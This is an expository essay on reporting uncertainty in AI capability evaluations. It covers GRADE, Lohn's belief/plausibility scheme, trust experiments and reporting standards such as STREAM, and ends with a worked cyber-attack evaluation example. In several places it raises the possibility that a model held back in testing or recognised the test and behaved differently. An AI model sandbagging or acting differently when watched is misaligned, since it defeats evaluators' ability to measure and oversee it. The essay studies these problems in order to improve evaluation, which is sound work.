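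GRADE allows a numerical estimate however weak the evidence, and presents the certainty rating beside it. It discourages panels from making strong recommendations when certainty is low. The rating reflects more than the quality of the evidence, because imprecision is also a reason for lowering it. A reader who marks an estimate down for both a wide interval and a low rating may therefore be counting the same doubt twice.

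Each system would report the network test differently. An IPCC report would probably describe the evidence as limited and give no likelihood, because one test with four unchecked premises doesn't establish a probability for real attacks. An intelligence analyst would write that there is "almost no chance" of harm in an attack, and state in a separate sentence that confidence is low. A GRADE reviewer would keep the 1% and its interval but lower the certainty, because simulated networks are indirect evidence about real ones and the model may have held back.

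### Certainty for, certainty against and ignorance

A label such as "low confidence" can mean either that the evidence is thin or that there is plenty on both sides. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes numbers that would distinguish the two. The brief is about "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn thinks experts who give a single probability mix up what the evidence shows with what they don't know.

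In his example, you are about to roll a six-sided die but have seen only three of its sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three could be anything.

- **Belief** is how strongly the evidence supports a star. You know of one star on six sides, so it is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.
- **Probability** is your estimate of how often a star would come up. One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might answer 1/3.

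The last answer needs the premise that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Belief and plausibility don't need it, and the gap between them shows how much depends on the sides you haven't seen.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and

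probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and estimates a 25% chance. The second has almost no evidence, and the little she has favours safety by three to one. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both can't tell that more research might change the second expert's mind completely but would hardly affect the first.

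When ignorance is large, the probability depends mostly on how we treat it. The second expert's 25% depends on Lohn's formula, which leaves ignorance out of the calculation. If we instead split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, her probability becomes 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, while the first expert's stays at 25%. For the die, an even split would give 42%.

Lohn also applies the idea to a study in which a group of experts worried about AI gave a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. Both groups could have had the same belief, 0.05%, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against extinction and how much they thought they didn't know. Lohn thinks, from what the participants said, that their beliefs probably did differ, but nobody asked them the questions that would have settled it.

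Lohn admits that the method has problems. There are several rules for combining experts' numbers, and they can give different results. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If they assign the rest of their belief to ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one expert's belief in a catastrophe conflicts with the other's belief that there will be none. Dempster's rule drops the conflicting part and rescales the rest, giving a belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules are for experts with independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different method that works more like an average.

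Lohn acknowledges that some combinations give paradoxical results. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each leaves 1% for a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

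Experts may also be worse at judging belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. Or they may be better at it, if the strength of evidence is easier to judge than the truth of a claim. There have been too few AI catastrophes to test which is true. Lohn mainly aims to describe and communicate the risk better, and he doesn't claim that the numbers would be more accurate.

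### Why a decision still needs a probability

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, object that someone who has to act can't use two numbers. Suppose a bet on the die costs £1 and pays £4 if a star comes up, so that it is worth taking when the chance of a star is above 25%. A bettor who went by belief (17%) would refuse it, and one who went by plausibility (67%) would accept it. Either way, the bettor acts as if she had judged the chance to be above or below 25%. A regulator who has to approve or block a model is in the same position.

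Bayesians can also represent the difference between Lohn's two experts by stating how far new evidence would change each expert's estimate. If an expert's 25% rests on the equivalent of four past cases, one of them bad, another bad case raises it to 2/5, or 40%. If it rests on 1,000 cases, 250 of them bad, another bad case raises it only to 25.1%. Lohn objects that describing an opinion with a full probability distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies.

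The two approaches conflict less in practice than in theory, because Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities. He also wants them to ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. In an AI evaluation, the answers would show whether a low estimate of risk comes from evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger. The probability informs the decision about release, and the two answers help to decide whether to run more tests first.

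### How readers take a range

People interpret words for probability differently. In 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por reported an experiment in which people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. They tended to put "very likely" well below 90% and "very unlikely" well above 10%, even with the IPCC's scale to consult, though printing the numbers next to the words helped.

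Evaluators may still worry that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, 1,122 people read a short text with an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure (1,484,000). Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant.

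The pooled results of all four experiments are below. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Compared with a bare number | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | d = −0.15 | d = −0.03 (not significant) |
| A sentence admitting uncertainty | d = −0.55 | d = −0.21 |

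The pattern also held for immigration, where people's views on the topic affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly less certain than those who saw it without a range, but they trusted it just as much.

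Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Adding a statement that the number was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. Another study, of 2,309 people in the UK, compared current deaths with a forecast for the coming week. Adding a range did not measurably lower trust in either case. This is encouraging for evaluators who have to make projections, as METR did for OpenAI's models.

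Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who hadn't realised a number was uncertain should trust it a little less once they find out. Readers seem less good at judging how uncertain it is. When the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range, people's ratings of the number's uncertainty did not change significantly. Readers had little context for judging whether a range was wide, so more explanation might help. But the finding suggests that someone who sees "1.0% to 6.8%" for the network test may not see it as much more uncertain than "0.8% to 1.2%".

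### What a low-quality label does

A range expresses doubt about the number itself, but untested premises usually raise doubts about the evidence behind it, so experiments on evidence-quality labels are more relevant to them. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies with a total of 6,489 people in the UK. All participants read an estimate of the share of people who test positive for COVID-19 who would die, and some also read a sentence about the quality of the evidence. All participants then rated how trustworthy the estimate was and how far they and the government should base decisions on it.

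The largest of the studies tested high, low and uncertain quality against no label at all:

| Compared with no label | Trustworthiness | Use in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" quality | d = −0.31 | d = −0.28 |
| Quality "could be high or could be low" | d = −0.22 (not significant) | d = −0.29 |
| "High" quality | d = +0.16 (not significant) | no difference |

An earlier study in the series found a clearer effect of uncertain quality on trust (d = −0.36). Explaining the label, for example by saying that experts disagreed or that data were lacking, made no significant difference. These effects are small to medium and concern what people said they would do, not what they did.

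The result for evidence of uncertain quality matters most for AI evaluations. An evaluator who writes that she hasn't checked a premise means something close to "The quality could be high or could be low." Readers treated evidence described this way much like evidence known to be bad, although an unchecked premise may well be true. METR's note that it had "not independently verified" OpenAI's statements could have had the same effect on its readers, though nobody has tested that.

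Government officials who read evaluation reports for a living may lose less trust than the public does when they see an honest label. In *Facilitating evidence uptake*, researchers interviewed users of a summary format meant for public-health decisions in German-speaking countries. Most considered the summary trustworthy, mainly because it carried the logo of Cochrane, an organisation known for its medical reviews. Many also mentioned the numbers and the grading of the evidence, and saw the grading as a sign of careful work. The interviews had no comparison group, though, and trusting a document is different from trusting each number in it.

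### How readers merge the estimate and the label

All three systems depend on readers judging the estimate separately from the quality of the evidence, and the COVID-19 experiments suggest that readers don't. In the second experiment, Schneider and colleagues showed 1,191 Americans the same percentages for eye protection and labelled the evidence high quality, low quality or not at all. Those who saw the "low" label rated eye protection as less *effective* than those who saw no label did (d = 0.19).

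This is partly sensible. Someone who has weak evidence should move back towards what she thought before, as with a flawed argument about the collider. If she had expected eye protection to do little, a low-certainty label should lower her estimate. But the label doesn't show whether the true effect is larger or smaller than reported, and readers can lower their estimates too much. In *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, one participant warned that people may misread "very low certainty" as meaning that a treatment doesn't work.

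This mistake could be dangerous when the estimate is of a risk. A reader who discounts a treatment because the evidence is weak becomes more cautious about relying on it. If she discounts a 1% risk of harm for the same reason, she worries less, although doubts about the premises behind such a low estimate should usually make her worry more. The experiments on eye protection can't show whether readers of an AI risk report would become more or less worried. An evaluator can avoid the problem by stating which way the estimate would change, for instance by writing, "If the model held back, the true risk is higher than 1%."

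Giving readers both a range and a label can also backfire. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested summaries of the glasses trial on people in the United States and Norway. The summaries described the overall certainty of the evidence in GRADE's terms, in plain language or not at all, and some included a margin of error. The researchers analysed answers from 995 people. The correct answer to how sure one could be about the benefit was "mixed but more unsure than sure".

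| Wording and margin of error | Correct answers, both countries |
|---|---|
| No wording, no margin | 52 of 166 (31%) |
| GRADE's terms, no margin | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| Plain language, no margin | 77 of 175 (44%) |
| Plain language with a margin | 54 of 169 (32%) |

Plain language helped, but the evidence on whether GRADE's terms helped was inconclusive. Adding a margin of error to the plain wording removed most of the benefit, because more people answered "very unsure". These readers seem to have added the sampling error to the doubts about quality and concluded that the evidence was worse than the researchers thought. The line between "more unsure than sure" and "very unsure" is a matter of judgement, so some of them may have been only slightly wrong.

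Most people also misread the margin of error. When the summary included one, 366 of 504 people (73%) failed to choose the statement that matched it, which was that glasses may reduce the chance of infection a little but might increase it a little. The margin still helped some readers see that the effect could go either way, since only about 2% chose that statement when the summary left the margin out.

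### The incentive to leave the label out

Labelling evidence "low quality" reduces readers' trust in an evaluator somewhat, while labelling it "high quality" increases their trust little or not at all. If labels are voluntary, an evaluator who wants to be trusted therefore has a reason to omit low labels and little reason to include high ones. A developer that wants to release a model has an even stronger reason to omit low labels, because they also make readers less willing to act on the estimate. Schneider and colleagues note that health officials might think it justified to omit a low label when they want people to take a harmless precaution, but argue that someone whose purpose is to inform should disclose weak evidence. A report on whether a model is safe to release should inform, even if its author also hopes for a particular decision.

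How much an evaluator gains by omitting a quality label depends on what readers assume without one. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were of high quality. Average trust was 4.07 with a low label, 4.48 with no label and 4.68 with a high one. The difference between no label and a high label was not significant, but as the novice trial showed, a non-significant difference doesn't mean two results are equal. The average for unlabelled evidence is about two thirds of the way from the "low" average to the "high" one. The researchers also offer another explanation, that people assume middling quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good. Under either explanation, readers trust weak evidence more than they should when it has no label.

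Schneider and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that readers who expect a label might treat its absence as a warning sign and react as they do to evidence of uncertain quality. If this is right, omitting a label would increase trust only while labels are optional, which is a reason for common disclosure rules. METR's reports show the problem with leaving labels optional. METR marked OpenAI's statements as unverified in November 2025, but its June 2026 summary had no such mark. If METR's readers resemble the people in these experiments, they would have trusted the June summary more.

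In the experiments, a range reduced trust less than either a low-quality label or a general admission of uncertainty, though the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable because the topics and doubts differed. An evaluator therefore has reason to express a doubt about a premise as a range wherever she can, and to explain in plain language which end depends on which premise. Where she can't, naming the unchecked premise gives readers more information than "low confidence" does. It may reduce trust just as much, since adding a reason to the label didn't reliably soften its effect in the COVID-19 studies.

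## Reporting standards for AI evaluations: listing premises and marking which were tested

A common reporting standard would remove the incentive to leave untested premises unreported. The strictest proposal, in *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), is for regulation to require developers to publish the premises behind their evaluations and justify each one to outside experts. A developer that can't do so would have to stop development.

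### Ten premises and a rule for stopping

For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart name three premises:

- The evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous ones either.
- Elicitation was good enough to reveal what the model can do.

How hard these premises are to justify depends on the danger. If the worry is that people will misuse the model, the evaluators only have to be better than those people at finding threats and getting results out of the model. That may be possible if the evaluators can use and further train a version without safety training, and the public can't. If the worry is that the model will act on its own, the evaluators have no human opponent to compare themselves with. They would have to get close to the limit of the model's abilities, and the model might still cause harm by a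 route that needs none of the skills they tested.

Seven more premises concern future models. Developers look for "precursor" abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones as a warning. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can hide a back door in complicated ones. Three of the seven are the premises listed above, applied to the next generation of models and to precursors. The other four are that dangerous abilities can't appear without the precursors, that the precursors appear early enough for a test to catch them before the dangerous abilities arrive, that evaluators track everything that makes models better, and that their forecasts are accurate. METR relied on premises like these when it projected the time horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead.

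Under the proposed rule, development should not continue if the evaluations show a high enough probability of danger, if the developer does not list its premises, or if its justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the premises must hold "with very high probability".

One objection is that no current evaluation could pass, and Barnett and Thiergart largely concede this. They write that many of the premises can't be justified well at present, and that no method exists for predicting the gap between precursors and dangerous abilities. In a follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they go further and argue that tests of behaviour can never set an upper limit on ability. Their best example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of memory error in software. The model initially succeeded in 5% of cases, but with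 a better agent program from a project called Naptime, it succeeded in 71% on the first attempt and in 100% when allowed several attempts.

The rule is even harder to satisfy in the cyber safety case, which rests on ten premises. To be 95% sure that all ten hold, a developer would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

Applied today, then, the rule would probably halt work on any high-risk model whose developer argues from test results that it lacks dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept this consequence. They put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk, as Ord and colleagues do for the collider. That position is coherent, but the rule has two weaknesses even for someone who holds it. First, someone has to decide which systems are high-risk before the stricter requirement applies, and that decision will often depend on the same kind of evaluation. Second, the rule treats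 every premise alike, although some could be false without changing the decision. If a model would still be harmless after its success rate rose fourteenfold, as GPT-4 Turbo's did, its developer has little need to prove that elicitation was perfect. A developer can also stop relying on a premise by assuming that the model has the dangerous ability and arguing that the safeguards are sufficient.

A more workable rule would therefore let the developer either justify a premise or show that the decision stands if it is false. The second option requires reporting how the result would change if the premise were false, which Barnett and Thiergart don't ask for. They do ask developers to say "how or whether" each premise is justified, but a justification can be an untested argument.

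### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that developers could follow immediately when reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and McCaslin and colleagues consider a report open to independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all that apply. Four groups of criteria bear most on untested premises.

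**Elicitation.** The developer has to identify the model version it tested and, if it released a different version, estimate how the two differ in ability. It has to list the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them. It also has to describe the prompts, tools and agent program and, for full credit, state the limits on time and compute.

**Uncertainty.** Each score needs a confidence interval or similar measure, along with the number of runs. The developer must also report results under different conditions, such as with other tools or weaker safeguards, or state that it didn't try any. In an invented example from the standard, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. With a better agent program, more resources and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%, far outside that interval.

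A developer that compares its model with people reports how many took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and how much time and help they got. If there is no human baseline, the developer explains why and offers another way to interpret the score. Otherwise readers can't tell what a score of 60% means.

**Interpretation.** The developer states its conclusion about risk and which tests contributed most to it. It also states what results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether it had registered this with anyone beforehand. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no such statement. The developer also reports any notable disagreement among its staff and how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release.

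STREAM's grading criteria come closest to requiring developers to say whether a premise was tested. If a model did the grading, the developer must say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader, and for full credit must report how well they agreed. Results under other elicitation conditions give some idea of how elicitation affects the score. But on whether the test represents the real danger, the developer only has to give a short justification and mention major limitations. Because STREAM covers only reporting, a report on a badly flawed evaluation can still meet every criterion.

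### How three model reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to three reports from that spring and scored each benchmark separately. The figures below show how many of the applicable criteria a report met at least partly.

| Model | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
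| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | The best-reported one | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | The best-reported ones | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports met seven of the criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete results that would have overturned their conclusions. Other gaps would have been easy to fill. The Gemini report left out human scores, for example, though other researchers had published them. When Reed and colleagues added these, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. (For one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison flatters the model.)

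The o3 report shows why disclosing a premise isn't always enough. OpenAI disclosed that it used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On this version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. When the test's designers had both models pick out all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been unable to register this nine-point difference, and readers of the report had no way of knowing that, even though they knew the format. OpenAI could hardly have warned of this particular gap, because the designers recommended the harder version only after the report came out.

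The developers wrote the scored reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose reports with unusually detailed documentation, so other companies' reports would probably have scored lower. All three helped write STREAM. They acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently, though they invited each company to object before they settled the grades. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

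### Evaluation Cards

A wider survey followed in June 2026, using different criteria. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that collects published results automatically, about 102,000 of them for 5,816 models. It attaches four signals to the results:

- whether the report includes the settings needed to repeat the test
- how complete the benchmark's documentation is
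- whether the score comes from the developer or from someone else
- whether scores from different sources agree

The site gives no grades. It shows readers what is missing and leaves the judgement to them.

In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting was missing. Only two were required for most tests, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

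Another headline figure is that the median benchmark had only three of its 28 documentation fields (10.7%) filled in. This partly reflects how many benchmarks had automatic summaries. The site fills most of the fields from summaries that a language model writes, and it had these for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a summary were 93% complete and the others 11%. Some of the missing information may well be in the benchmarks' own papers.

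Comparing scores from different sources is the most useful way to detect untested premises. Three organisations had published scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Sampling error at the lower score is only about three percentage points either way, so most of the gap must come from something else, probably differences in how the organisations ran the test. The gap gives readers a rough measure of how much those choices can change a score, even if nobody has explained them. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. The site can also exaggerate disagreement when it treats two different benchmarks as one.

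The three proposals ask for different things:

| | Is the premise disclosed? | Was it tested? | How would the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Declare and Justify* | Yes, for every premise | Only as part of a justification | Not required |
| STREAM | Yes, for those its questions cover | Required for automated grading | Required for conditions the developer tried |
| Evaluation Cards | Shows which settings are missing | Not shown | Visible if several sources report a score |

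None of them requires all three answers for every important premise.

### What disclosure costs

An example question about a pathogen may be dangerous to publish, and a description of elicitation may help attackers or competitors. McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out such details if an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, sees them and provides a statement for the report. Barnett and Thiergart similarly exempt anything that would alert attackers to a new threat. Such redactions are reasonable, but readers must then rely on the independent body, much as readers of METR's work on Anthropic had to trust METR's interpretation of redacted evidence. The body should therefore explain in its statement what it checked, as well as what it saw.

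Tight deadlines also make reporting harder. Safety teams have sometimes had only days, or even hours, between the results and a release. McCaslin and colleagues reply that developers can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences about work they have already done. They supply a three-page template and suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. This makes reporting faster, but it doesn't shorten the testing. A team can write in a minute that nobody compared the automated grader with human experts, but the comparison may take experts days. STREAM gives full credit to developers who briefly explain why they skipped the comparison, so it can't force them to do it. Still, even a hurried team has no excuse for leaving the line blank when it can write "untested".

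The hardest problem to avoid is a long list of caveats that nobody uses. According to Ghosh and colleagues, few evaluators have adopted earlier forms and checklists of this kind, so their site fills in its fields automatically. By default it shows a plain-language summary, which might say that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. The people interviewed liked the site, but Ghosh and colleagues haven't yet tested systematically whether it helps readers. Automation can only find what someone has published, so it misses most of what evaluators did or failed to do before and during a test.

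Long forms also create a risk of what Ghosh and colleagues call "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation. To guard against this, they give no grades and state that completeness isn't rigour, though they admit that people may misread a complete form anyway. McCaslin and colleagues instead dropped questions whose value to a reviewer was unclear and made the rest specific. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. With either approach, a reader still can't tell which of twenty caveats matters unless the evaluator works out how each one could affect the result.

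### A worked entry

The network test from the beginning can serve as an example. The model got into 100 of 10,000 simulated networks, which gives a 1% chance of harm per attack (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%) if four premises hold. Suppose that the evaluator has since checked what she could, and that the developer will release the model only if the chance of harm per attack is below 3%. Her entry might look like this:

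| Premise | Status | Likely error | Estimate if false | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring is right | **Tested.** All 100 recorded break-ins were real, and the program caught all 300 that she planted | Slightly too low, if at all | About 1% | None needed |
| The model did its best | **Partly tested.** Two other agent programs did no better, but nobody trained the model further for the task | Too low | 1% to 14% | Give a team with more skill and resources than the likely attackers two months to improve the result |
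| The model behaves in use as it does in the test | **Partly tested.** It said that it was in a test in 400 runs and broke into none of those networks, but it may have noticed silently in others | Probably too low | 1% to 5% | Make some networks look more like a test than others and compare the results |
| The tasks represent the danger | **Untested** | Unknown | 0.1% to 10% | Attack copies of 300 real networks, with their owners' consent |

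She should also say where the estimates in the fourth column come from, because they differ in quality. The 5% comes from her own data. The rate would rise from 1% to 5% if the model would have broken into all 400 networks it recognised as tests. She got the 14% by applying GPT-4 Turbo's fourteenfold improvement to the 1%, which relies on a single precedent from a different task. The range for unrepresentative tasks is the opinion of security experts she consulted.

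To combine the premises, she needs a probability that each is false. She judges this to be 15% for the model's effort, 10% for its behaviour in use and 10% for the tasks, and treats the scoring as settled. If at most one premise is false, all of them hold with a probability of 65%, and the law of total probability gives

Low end: 0.65 × 1% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.10 × 1% + 0.10 × 0.1% ≈ 0.9%

High end: 0.65 × 1% + 0.15 × 14% + 0.10 × 5% + 0.10 × 10% ≈ 4.3%

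The conditional estimate is below the developer's limit, but the high end of the unconditional one isn't. Confirming that the model did its best would bring the high end under the limit, to 2.3%. Confirming only that the tasks are representative would lower it to about 3.4%, and confirming only the premise about behaviour in use would lower it to about 3.9%. The premise to check first is therefore the one about effort, even though she has partly tested it and hasn't tested the tasks at all. An entry that only marked premises as tested or untested would have led readers to check the wrong one first.

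The entry should also state that the total leaves out cases in which two premises fail together, as they would if the model recognised the test and held back.

Most people will read only the summary, so the decisive premise has to be in it:

If attackers can't get the model to do better than it did in our test, it has about a 1% chance of causing harm each time it attacks a company network. We have only partly checked whether they can. If they can, the chance could be as high as 14%. Allowing for this and two smaller doubts, our overall estimate is 0.9% to 4.3%, so we can't yet say that the risk is below the 3% limit for release.

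The condition comes before the 1% in the same sentence, so anyone who quotes the full sentence also quotes the condition. The second sentence says which way the estimate would move if the condition failed.
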